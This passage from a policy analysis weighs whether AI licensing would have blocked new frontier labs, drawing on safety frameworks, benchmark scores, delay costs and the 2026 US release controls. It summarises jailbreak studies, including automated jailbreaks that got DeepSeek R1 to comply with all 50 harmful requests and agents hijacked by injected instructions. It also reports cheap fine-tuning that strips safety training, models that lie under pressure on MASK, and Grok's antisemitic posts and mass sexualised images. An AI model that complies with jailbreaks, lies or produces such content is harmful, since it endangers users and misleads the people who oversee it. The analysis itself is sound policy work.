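Most of the evidence about the entrants comes from what they chose to publish. A company that published no bioweapons tests may have run none, or may have run some without disclosing them. A licensing agency could have asked which was true. It would also have put the burden of proof on the applicant, so a company with no evidence of safety could have failed even if its model was harmless. Evidence that a company's safeguards actually failed is rarer, and comes from cases where outsiders got a model to help with something seriously harmful or thieves broke into the company's systems.

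The fullest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using the institute's evidence up to 3 June 2026. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F overall, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+.

These grades are a poor guide to who would have got a licence. The institute gives credit for some things that no agency in the test cases would have asked about, such as whether a company's leaders signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The three failing companies also didn't answer its survey, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did. And the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. The evidence behind the grades is more useful:

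| June 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published tests for dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | No | No |
| Outside testing before release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated | No public sign | No public sign |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independent review of the company's own tests | No public sign | No public sign | No public sign | No public sign | No public sign | No public sign | No public sign |
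| Weights of its best model | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
| Grade for risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | F | F |

The entrants would have applied for their first licences in 2024, about two years before any of this evidence appeared. At that time, xAI had published much less than it has now.

### What xAI had in place

xAI would have needed a capability licence in August 2024, to release Grok-2. Three months earlier, around a summit in Seoul, it had joined other developers in promising to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. By August it hadn't published one.

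On 10 February 2025, a week before Grok-3 came out, xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework that covered only future models "not currently in development". It therefore excluded Grok-3, the first model for which the company would have needed a compute licence. xAI planned to update the draft within three months but missed that deadline, according to The Midas Project, a watchdog group cited in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025).

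xAI's next model, Grok 4, did no better. On 8 July 2025, the day before its launch, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI deleted the posts and apologised, blaming a faulty update. Less than a week later, the US Department of Defense awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, so at least some American officials didn't think the episode disqualified the company. xAI published its final safety framework on 20 August, together with a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes the card as the company's first. Grok-2, Grok-3 and Grok 4 had all gone on sale without one.

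In its final framework, xAI (2025) set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on a private test that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity group. It must also lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to say things they don't believe. AI Lab Watch objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, and a limit of 50% is not very demanding.

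The rest of the framework is uneven. The plan for biological and chemical weapons is sensible and specific. xAI identified five steps that a weapon-maker would have to get through, from planning to laboratory methods, and it uses filters to block conversations about them. For cyberattacks, it relied on the model's ordinary training to refuse requests, reasoning that outside testers had found its models less able than a human professional. Its emergency plans state that xAI "may" notify the police and "may" shut the system down if it learns of an imminent catastrophe, but they don't commit it to doing either. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that the company's procedures don't tie a failed test to a decision about release.

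xAI also claimed that its security could stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Nobody outside has confirmed this. Even if it was true, it would satisfy only an agency that worried about criminals and not about foreign intelligence services. In February and May 2025, people had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation. Changing instructions isn't the same as stealing weights, but an auditor would have wanted to know who had access to what.

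In August 2024 xAI had no public answer to the first three questions on the checklist. A year later it had partial answers to several of them. It might have had better answers in private, but the missed deadline suggests it was still writing its policy in the spring of 2025.

### How the entrants' models behave in independent tests

A company can have poor paperwork and a fairly safe model. The next table shows scores that the Future of Life Institute collected in May 2026 from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and the Center for AI Safety.

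| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, resistance to jailbreaks (higher is better) | 94 | 99 | 87 | 91 | 68 | 47 |
| AIR-Bench, harmful requests refused (higher is better) | 86 | 93 | 77 | 77 | 78 | 40 |
| Hazardous virology questions answered (lower is better) | 42 | 84 | 100 | 44 | 100 | 100 |
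| Success of attacks on AI agents (lower is better) | 45 | 42 | 68 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| MASK, lying under pressure (lower is better) | 17 | 10 | 54 | 48 | 33 | 59 |

A *jailbreak* is a request worded to get round a model's safeguards. The Center for AI Safety describes its virology measure as a refusal rate but counts lower scores as better, so the table lists it as the share of questions a model answered.

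Grok 4.3 does about as well as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on these tests. It resists jailbreaks slightly better, lies slightly less, and answers far fewer dangerous questions about viruses, perhaps because of xAI's filters. It is much worse at resisting attacks when it works as an agent, carrying out tasks on a user's behalf. A regulator that relied on these tests alone would have struggled to justify refusing xAI a license while approving Google.

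The results also show how arbitrary a pass mark can be. Under xAI's own 50% limit on MASK, Grok 4.3 passes narrowly, DeepSeek's model passes comfortably, and Google's fails, though the Center for AI Safety may have run the test differently from xAI. Grok's 44% on virology doesn't prove that xAI broke its promise to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, because the two tests use different questions.

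xAI's worst failure had nothing to do with viruses. In January 2026, people used Grok to undress photographs of real people, at a rate of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour during one 24-hour period. Researchers estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, of which some 23,000 depicted children. xAI first blamed its users. On 15 January it announced that it had blocked such editing through Grok's account on X, but investigators found that the separate Grok app still allowed it. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X.

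Whether this would have kept xAI from getting a licence depends on what the licence covered. The compute licence covers catastrophic risks such as bioweapons, so an official might have had no power to refuse xAI over the images. Under the capability licence, xAI would have needed a working programme for reporting incidents and preventing harm, and its slow, partial response would have counted against it. The tiered permit's panel could also have considered the company's reputation.

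### DeepSeek and Mistral

DeepSeek would have needed its first licence in December 2024, to offer V3 to Americans. It hadn't signed the Seoul commitments, and by June 2026 it hadn't published a safety framework or any results from testing its flagship model for dangerous abilities.

There is also evidence that R1's safeguards failed. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used automated jailbreaks to test R1 on 50 harmful requests chosen at random from HarmBench, and it complied with all 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 did nearly as badly in the same test, so the problem wasn't limited to entrants.

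In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, published a larger comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Using a common jailbreak, its testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents running on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their tasks. The American government has an interest in making a Chinese competitor look bad, but the independent scores from 2026 also put DeepSeek well behind OpenAI and Anthropic on jailbreaks and attacks on agents.

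These numbers matter less for a licence than they seem to, because a model that never refuses is dangerous only if it can provide dangerous information. If V3 couldn't have helped anyone build a bioweapon, an official concerned only with catastrophes could have approved it despite its weak safeguards. When V3 came out, nobody published tests that would have settled whether it could provide such help.

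DeepSeek's ordinary security was also poor. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million records, including users' chats and login tokens for its software. The researchers couldn't find a security contact, so they messaged LinkedIn profiles they guessed belonged to employees. The database was closed within about half an hour, but DeepSeek never replied. An auditor would have failed DeepSeek on the fourth and fifth questions for this, even though it was giving its weights away.

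Mistral would have applied in July 2024, to release Mistral Large 2. Like xAI, it had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Two years later, Mistral still hadn't. It did sign the whole of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. But signing takes little effort, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave little weight to commitments that had produced no framework.

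Mistral's model also scored worst of the six in four of the five tests above and tied for last in the other. Mistral's leaders have consistently played down catastrophic risks, according to the institute, so the company may have considered these safeguards a low priority. In May 2026, hackers stole about 450 repositories containing its source code and training data, though Mistral said its core systems and users' data were unaffected.

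Mistral has the weakest case of the three on behaviour, and DeepSeek has the weakest on published commitments. Neither had done the work that Anderljung and colleagues described, at least in public.

### Two companies with little to judge

The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade Thinking Machines or Safe Superintelligence. Thinking Machines did hold back the weights of Inkling 2 Small for outside testing, but this was four months after it would have needed its first capability licence. Holding them back also doesn't show how strict the testers were or what the company would have done about a bad result.

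With Safe Superintelligence, we can't even tell missing evidence from evidence of failure, because outsiders had no model to test. The company's name shows what it intended, and Ilya Sutskever's research record might have reassured an official, but the official couldn't have used either to answer any of the five questions. In 2024 the company also had too few staff to assign many to a separate safety team.

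In their 2023 paper, Anderljung and colleagues give "avoiding large jumps in capabilities between model generations" as an example of a stricter standard. This could have been a bigger obstacle, but they say such practices need more development, so the compute licence doesn't include it. It would have made licensing difficult for any company trying to catch up, as xAI was with Grok-3. An official could have allowed Grok-3 on the grounds that it was no great leap beyond what other companies already offered. That argument would not have helped Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence.

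### The same checklist for the incumbents

Three of the four incumbents had published their first safety frameworks by the summer of 2024: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three were also testing their models for dangerous abilities. An agency that required reasonable evidence of each item on the checklist could probably have licensed them.

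A strict official could have refused both Meta, an incumbent, and Mistral, an entrant, in the same week. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, and Mistral released Mistral Large 2 the next day. Meta had tested whether its model helped people plan chemical and biological attacks, and had reported no significant effect. But it didn't publish a safety framework until February 2025, and it had no more control than Mistral over what people did with the weights. In the Future of Life Institute's first index, in December 2024, Meta got an F and xAI a D-.

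The incumbents would also have had trouble with a tougher test. By June 2026 none of the nine companies had publicly commissioned an independent review of its safety tests. None had run a human uplift trial on its current flagship model, which would measure how much the model helps volunteers with a dangerous task by comparing them with volunteers who attempt it without the model. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers. At OpenAI, those testers finished their work on GPT-5.5 only after many employees had started using the model, too late to satisfy a licence that covers internal use.

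Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if a model became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. An agency that required an unconditional promise to pause would have had to refuse companies that were once willing to make one.

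**The standard would have favoured incumbents most if the agency had set it at the level the best of them had already reached.** Nearly every company could have met a standard that required only a short policy and a few tests, after some hurried work, but nearly all would have failed at first if it had required fully independent audits. If the standard had fallen between these, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could have applied with what they already had, while xAI and Mistral would have started from scratch. The agency would most likely have chosen this middle level, because officials who write a new standard tend to begin with what the leading companies already do.

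This means a new company would have had extra work to do before it could compete, even if nobody had designed the rules to keep it out. That wouldn't make the standard unfair, because testing whether a model can help someone make bioweapons is a good idea whoever thought of it first.

### Whether an open-weight model could pass

A developer's two main safeguards are training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. The filters are separate programs on the company's own computers, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The model's tendency to refuse is in the weights, but a user can remove it with a little more training. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid most of the safety training in Meta's largest Llama 2 model with one chip and less than $200.

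The Future of Life Institute found no safeguards against this kind of tampering in the open models from DeepSeek, Mistral, Meta, xAI, Alibaba or Z.ai. If a licence had required safeguards to keep working after release, none of these models would have qualified. Monitoring copies on other people's machines would be difficult too.

Developers could try to solve the problem earlier by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by removing texts related to biological threats before training small models, which then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and filtering may work less well on a much larger model that can infer what it never read. The research also came too late to help Mistral or DeepSeek in 2024.

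An agency could instead have tested how dangerous a model is without its safeguards. The developer or an outside tester would remove the model's refusals, train it to be as harmful as possible and see what it could do. OpenAI did roughly this before it released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, and concluded that they stayed below its threshold for high risk. A model that passes such a test can be safe to publish even if every user removes its safeguards.

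Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-V3 would probably have met the standards. Both were about as capable as the original GPT-4 or somewhat more so, and Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the models then in use did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety. This isn't certain, because V3 was better than any model available when they wrote, and nobody had published the right tests.

Safety standards get harder to meet as models improve. By 2026, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.7 would help people make known biological weapons, so it kept strong protections on the model. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as high risk for biology and for cyberattacks. Meta found that its Muse Spark model was high risk for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and moderate or lower with them. If Meta had published the weights, users could have removed the safeguards.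 Google concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro fell below its own threshold for these weapons. Either the companies disagree about what counts as dangerous, or their models differ more than their general test scores suggest.

Any licence that takes such risks seriously would have been difficult for companies like DeepSeek and Mistral. They could probably have published their weights legally in 2024. As their models approached the abilities of the best closed ones, they would have had to publish only weaker models or sell access to the best ones without releasing the weights. Mistral already sold access to some of its models this way. The change would have been bigger for DeepSeek, since open weights were a large part of why anyone outside China used its models.

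Anderljung and colleagues seem to have wanted roughly this outcome. They called open publication of ordinary models an important public good and urged much more restraint with frontier models.

### Whether a failed applicant would have complied

None of the entrants needed a licence for anything they did. xAI could ignore its own deadline because it faced no penalty. If it had needed a framework to sell Grok-2, it would have had a strong reason to write one, and the middle budget of $10 million a year would have paid for the tests and staff.

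xAI's later behaviour supports this. xAI (2025) reissued its framework on 31 December 2025, the day before California's SB 53 took effect. The version that xAI (2026) published on 30 June 2026 borrows terms from the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, and came about a month before the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The company had missed a deadline it set for itself and then produced the documents in time for two that governments had set.

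Producing safety documents is easier than making a product safe, though. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave xAI a D overall. In 2026, the institute's reviewers still gave the company's framework a D, and its overall grade fell to an F. When xAI promised to stop Grok from digitally undressing people, it blocked one way of doing this but left another available. An agency that inspected only paperwork would probably have approved xAI, while one that tested the product might have sent it back for changes more than once.

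DeepSeek has more experience than the American companies with mandatory checks before a model's public release. Chinese rules require providers to file details of their algorithms and assess the security of their services before launch, with penalties that include suspension and the loss of a licence. These checks deal mainly with illegal content and personal data, and no binding national rule in China covers frontier risks such as bioweapons, but they show that DeepSeek can prepare an application when it has to. The peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, also included a safety evaluation that the original had lacked, so DeepSeek can evidently do some safety evaluation when someone whose approval it wants asks for it.

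Mistral is the best evidence that some entrants would not have met the standards. It left the safety promise it made in Seoul unfulfilled for two years, though it had plenty of money. Its leaders doubted the risks, so perhaps it thought the work was pointless. But breaking the promise carried no penalty, and a company can obey a rule it thinks is silly. Mistral campaigned against the AI Act and then signed the code that helps companies comply with it.

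A developer can change its safety practices substantially in a short time, as Meta did. Between the end of 2024 and June 2026, Meta rose from an F to a D+ in the institute's index, published a framework, and hired several outside groups to test Muse Spark. It also stopped publishing the weights of its best model. Meta is far richer than any of the entrants, but most of these steps cost little compared with training a model.

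A regulator would therefore probably have refused xAI a license in August 2024, but probably not permanently. xAI took 15 months to finish the framework it promised in Seoul. It would surely have moved faster with Grok-2 waiting for approval, but it would still have had to hire people, choose tests and find outsiders to run some of them. It couldn't have sold the model until it finished.

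## What waiting times and official discretion would have done

xAI would have needed months to get its safety paperwork in order, and it would have kept spending throughout. Its chips would have lost value whether or not the company could use them, its researchers would have drawn salaries, and its rivals would have released better models. A company that can afford a licence and would eventually pass every test can still fail this way.

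The damage depends mainly on how long the wait is. The tiered permit gives officials 60 days for each decision. The senators' framework behind the capability licence and the proposals behind the compute licence set no deadline, so the example below uses waits of 3, 12 and 24 months.

### Adding a delay to xAI's timetable

xAI started in March 2023 and released Grok-1 eight months later. In 2024 it put 100,000 H100 chips into Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, and said that the work took 122 days. Musk announced on 22 July that training had begun there, and Grok-3 came out on 17 February 2025.

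The chips cost about $3 billion. If they stay useful for four years, they lose roughly $62 million in value each month, which is more than the highest estimate of licence costs for a whole year ($40 million).

How much waiting for permission to train would have delayed xAI would have depended on when it applied. If it had applied on the first day of construction, the first four months of waiting would not have delayed training, because it had no cluster to use yet.

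| Wait | Grok-3 release if xAI applied once Colossus was ready | Value the idle chips lose | Release if xAI applied when construction began | Value the idle chips lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | May 2025 | $190 million | February 2025 | None |
| 12 months | February 2026 | $750 million | October 2025 | $500 million |
| 24 months | February 2027 | $1.5 billion | October 2026 | $1.25 billion |

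xAI could have survived any of these losses, since it had raised about $12 billion by the end of 2024. It could also have reduced them by using the chips for smaller models or renting them out, as it now does to Anthropic. At $2 an hour, 100,000 chips would bring in about $146 million a month. (Under the tiered permit it might not have had this option, because it would have needed a permit for the cluster itself.)

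More seriously, a delay would have lost Grok-3 its place near the frontier. When it came out in February 2025, an early version ranked first on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. By the end of May, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI had released o3 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4. After a three-month delay, Grok-3 would have been one of several good models instead of briefly leading. A one-year delay would have pushed its release to February 2026, six months after GPT-5 went on sale.

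Open-weight models make this worse, because customers can run them without paying the developer. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average, though its estimate a year earlier had been closer to a year. If the newer estimate is right, a closed model that waited three months for approval would compete with free models of similar quality from the day it went on sale. One that waited a year would be well behind them, and it is hard to see who would pay for it.

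A delay before training does less harm than a delay after it, because a company waiting to train can improve its plans, while a finished model mostly becomes outdated. If xAI had had to wait two years to train Grok-3, it would have trained a better model, though on ageing chips.

Short delays can also add up. xAI released Grok-1.5, Grok-2, Grok-3 and Grok-4 within 16 months. If each had waited three months for approval, and xAI could not have started the next model until then, Grok-4 would have come out a year late. It would have been three months late if xAI had kept working on the next model during each wait.

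The analysis so far assumes that xAI waited alone. If OpenAI and Google had waited just as long, xAI would have kept its place relative to them, and only companies outside the licensing system, such as DeepSeek in its home market, would have gained. This is roughly what would have happened under the capability licence. But under the compute licence, xAI was probably the first company over the threshold, so it might have waited for months while its rivals released models that needed no permission. A wait would also have hurt OpenAI less, because it could have kept selling ChatGPT.

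### New banks after 2008

Among other licensed industries, American banking has the best evidence on entry. A new bank needs a charter from a state or federal regulator, and usually deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Well over 100 new banks opened in a typical year before the financial crisis, but fewer than one a year opened afterwards. In 2009 the FDIC toughened its rules by extending the period of close supervision for new banks from three years to seven. It reversed this change in 2016.

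Interest rates had also fallen almost to zero, which makes it hard for a new bank to earn money by lending, so regulation may not explain the whole decline in new banks. In *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016), Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, tried to separate the effects of regulation and economic conditions. They used data from 1976 to 2013 to estimate how economic conditions affect the decision to open a bank, and then estimated how many banks would have opened after the crisis if the rules had stayed the same. They concluded that at least 75% of the decline would have happened anyway.

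That leaves up to a quarter that could be due to regulation, though they caution that its separate effect is hard to measure. Interest rates don't seem to be the full explanation either, because fewer than ten new banks opened each year in 2023 and 2024, even though short-term rates were above 4%. Online competitors and the long decline of small local banks may be part of the reason.

Unlike AI companies, banks hold deposits that the government insures, so it has a financial reason to be wary of new banks. A typical new bank is also a small local business, for which a year of legal work is a large expense. Low interest rates hurt banks, whereas investors were pouring money into AI between 2023 and 2025, so a licensing regime would have had to deter companies during a boom. The banking evidence is mainly a reason not to blame licensing for every company that fails to enter a market.

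The comparison became less hypothetical in October 2026, when Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed licensing AI companies much like national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a new authority would approve smaller companies, and Congress would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more. Mistral passed that value in its first year. A company also couldn't own both AI systems and AI infrastructure, so xAI would have had to give up either Grok or Colossus.

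### Drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now takes about a year from the application to complete a standard review of a new compound, and about eight months for a priority review. The clinical trials before the application take years.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues found in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (2010) that the first drugs for a given disease tended to get through review faster than later ones. Carpenter had argued in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that an honest regulator can produce this pattern, although the obvious explanation is capture, meaning that the companies have won the regulator over. Patients press much harder for the first treatment for a disease than for the fifth, so officials have less reason to hurry later drugs. Officials are also more comfortable with companies whose work they know.

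Something similar could easily have happened to Grok-2. By August 2024 the public had several chatbots of about that quality, so few people would have complained if an official had taken another three months, whereas millions of users would have been waiting for OpenAI's next model. The parallel isn't exact, because Carpenter and his colleagues measured the order in which drugs reached a market, not the age of the companies, and an established company can be late to release a drug for a new disease.

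Drug companies can also put up with delays that would ruin an AI company. The disease doesn't change while they wait. Since 1984, American law has let them extend their patents to recover some of the time lost in review, but xAI would have had no similar compensation for a year's delay.

A deadline could limit delays, and the FDA has had one for most of its history. *Certified Safe* notes that the 1938 drug law gave officials 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, the same period as in the tiered permit, and that Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster. But in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to turn out to have safety problems than drugs approved at other times. An understaffed AI agency might also rush approvals, or refuse applications as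 a precaution.

### Aircraft and reactors

Aircraft approval takes much longer. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012 and got its certificate in March 2017. The plane updated a 1960s design, so Boeing only had to prove that what it had changed was safe. The Federal Aviation Administration also let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking. A newcomer with a new design has neither advantage. The arrangement didn't make the aircraft safe either, since two of them crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

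An AI agency could easily have adopted a similar shortcut. If it had licensed GPT-4 and then reviewed only the changes in each later version, OpenAI would have had a shorter wait than xAI for a model of the same quality. None of the three test cases includes such a shortcut, but it would be a sensible way for an overworked official to save time.

Nuclear licensing is the most discouraging example. NuScale, a company founded in 2007 to build small reactors, applied for approval of its design at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023. It says preparing the application took more than $500 million and two million hours of work. Its first customer cancelled ten months after the approval, when the expected price of the electricity had risen sharply. Another newcomer, Oklo, waited almost two years and was then refused in January 2022 because the regulator wanted more information.

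If approval of a frontier model had taken six years, no entrant would have survived, and Grok-3 would come out in 2031. But aircraft and reactors take years to design and build whatever the regulator does, and customers use them for decades. A reactor design from 2016 was still worth building in 2023. Tests of an AI model take weeks or months, so an agency has no technical reason to take years. It might still take years if it doesn't know what to test for, which is a real possibility with such a new technology.

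### Who decides, and on what grounds

Officials who can delay an application can also refuse it. Under the tiered permit, the panel scores an applicant's resources and reputation, its "willingness" to carry out its plans, and its record of predicting what its models will be able to do. A company training its first large model had no such record, whereas OpenAI had been making these predictions for years by 2024.

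Mowshowitz warned that these criteria could be a prelude to refusing Elon Musk a permit, or to "generally locking out newcomers".

Under a licensing regime, Elon Musk's xAI could have expected three different receptions from officials within a year, despite having much the same safety record throughout. It would have asked for permission to train Grok-3 in the second half of 2024, when Joe Biden's officials were in charge and Musk was campaigning for Donald Trump. By the time it would have asked to release the model, in February 2025, Musk was working in Trump's White House. Grok-4 came out in July 2025, a month after the two men had fallen out in public and Trump had threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies.

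But fixed rules have a problem too, as Mowshowitz points out. A company can usually find a way around them. It could stop a training run just below 10^26 FLOP, or train a model to do well on the one test the agency uses. He argues that if officials may not consider whether a company is acting in bad faith, they need rules strict enough to protect against companies that do, and every other company has to meet those rules as well. That would also be hard on newcomers. Even so, he was uncomfortable with how much trust this bill required.

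The bill includes some protection against favouritism besides the right to appeal. The Senate would have to confirm the president's choice to head the agency. Senior officials couldn't own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and they couldn't lobby for three years after leaving. These rules would make capture harder, but they would also have excluded many of the people who understood frontier models best in 2024, and an agency without them might have been slower.

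Whether waiting times or official discretion would be worse depends partly on who holds office. In 2026, though, the US government started to decide when companies could release their models, without fixed rules or a way to appeal.

### The release controls of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on frontier models that could help people carry out cyberattacks. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells the security agencies to build a classified test, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive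 order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the ban covered its own foreign employees, and that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. The department's letter gave no specific reason. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had raised concerns about jailbreaks. Amazon makes AI models of its own, so a competitor's warning helped take Anthropic's best models off the market.

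The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent that time working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Fable came back with tighter safeguards that passed users' requests to a weaker model more often.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. At the government's request, it instead offered the model only to a small group of partners. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer. OpenAI said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the planned date.

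### Whether this was licensing

People who disagree about most AI policy agreed that the government had created a licensing regime. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that it was the worst version of one, with no thresholds or formal testing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, warned that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which he had invested. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "a licensing system in disguise" and argued that it was worse in some ways than an FDA for AI, because the FDA at least has to give technical reasons that a company can challenge.

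Others took the word "voluntary" at face value. Victoria Espinel, who heads a trade group for software companies, welcomed the order's "voluntary and phased approach", and a technology executive quoted in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* said it seemed to avoid an approval regime. Both were reacting to the text of the order, but the case for calling it licensing relies mostly on what the government did to Anthropic afterwards. Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer could still refuse to take part and bet that nothing would happen, but he thinks this unlikely after June.

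The sceptics have a point legally, since no statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. But this makes little difference to a company deciding whether to release one, because it may have to withdraw the model overnight after releasing it.

### Who had to wait

Both companies that had to wait were incumbents, and their delays of 18 and 12 days were much shorter than the three months in the xAI example. These cases show that officials can act quickly when the applicants are famous and the whole industry is watching. A start-up's application might not get the same attention.

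The same 18 days could also have harmed an entrant more. Anthropic kept selling its other models throughout, but Thinking Machines had only one large model of its own in July 2026, so a similar order would have left it with little to sell except Tinker.

In practice, the government seems to have left companies like Thinking Machines alone. It finished the voluntary framework by early August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the framework, that it would not apply to open-weight models. That would exempt Inkling, DeepSeek's models and Mistral's open ones. In 2023, critics of licensing had instead expected open models to suffer first. RANE, a risk consultancy, argued that the limits on American companies could help their Chinese rivals.

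But newcomers were also at a disadvantage because the government didn't publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the government previewed the rules for selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework. A new company with a closed model can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen, while OpenAI has been through the process twice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Sam Altman called the review of OpenAI's next model, Astra, "productive".

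xAI is the odd one out, because by 2026 it was on the inside. It had agreed to government reviews before the June order, along with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. In September, Musk joined the heads of five other companies in signing a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, argues that the signatories were writing future rules around things they already did. That is probably too strong for xAI, given its thin record on outside testing, but a later entrant might well have to meet standards that xAI helped to choose.

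### Deadlines in the newer bills

Congress has since begun considering a legal basis for these powers. In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems, but only those that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Almost any new company would fall below the revenue threshold.

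The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, is the bill that deals most directly with waiting. It would require developers of covered models to let the NSA review the models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline.

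With the deadline, a slow official could have delayed xAI in February 2025 by at most two months, which the company could have managed. The deadline would have helped less against a hostile official, because the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. An official who wanted to keep a company waiting could meet the deadline with a list of demands that took a year to satisfy.

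## Academic, non-profit and small commercial labs

Most organisations that train language models, including universities, public research centres, non-profits and small companies, aren't trying to reach the frontier. Few of them have ever had the half a billion dollars that Mistral had when it would first have needed approval. An expensive licence might have made these labs stop training models while xAI paid the fee.

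*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) argues the opposite, that a compute threshold lets regulators target dangerous systems "without burdening small companies, academic institutions, and individual researchers", because a leading model costs millions of dollars to train.

The compute licence would not have applied to any of the small labs' models described below. The capability licence would probably not have affected these labs until late 2025. The tiered permit would have affected them much more, and by early 2026 an American non-profit and a start-up with about 30 employees would have needed permits.

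### How much computing power they use

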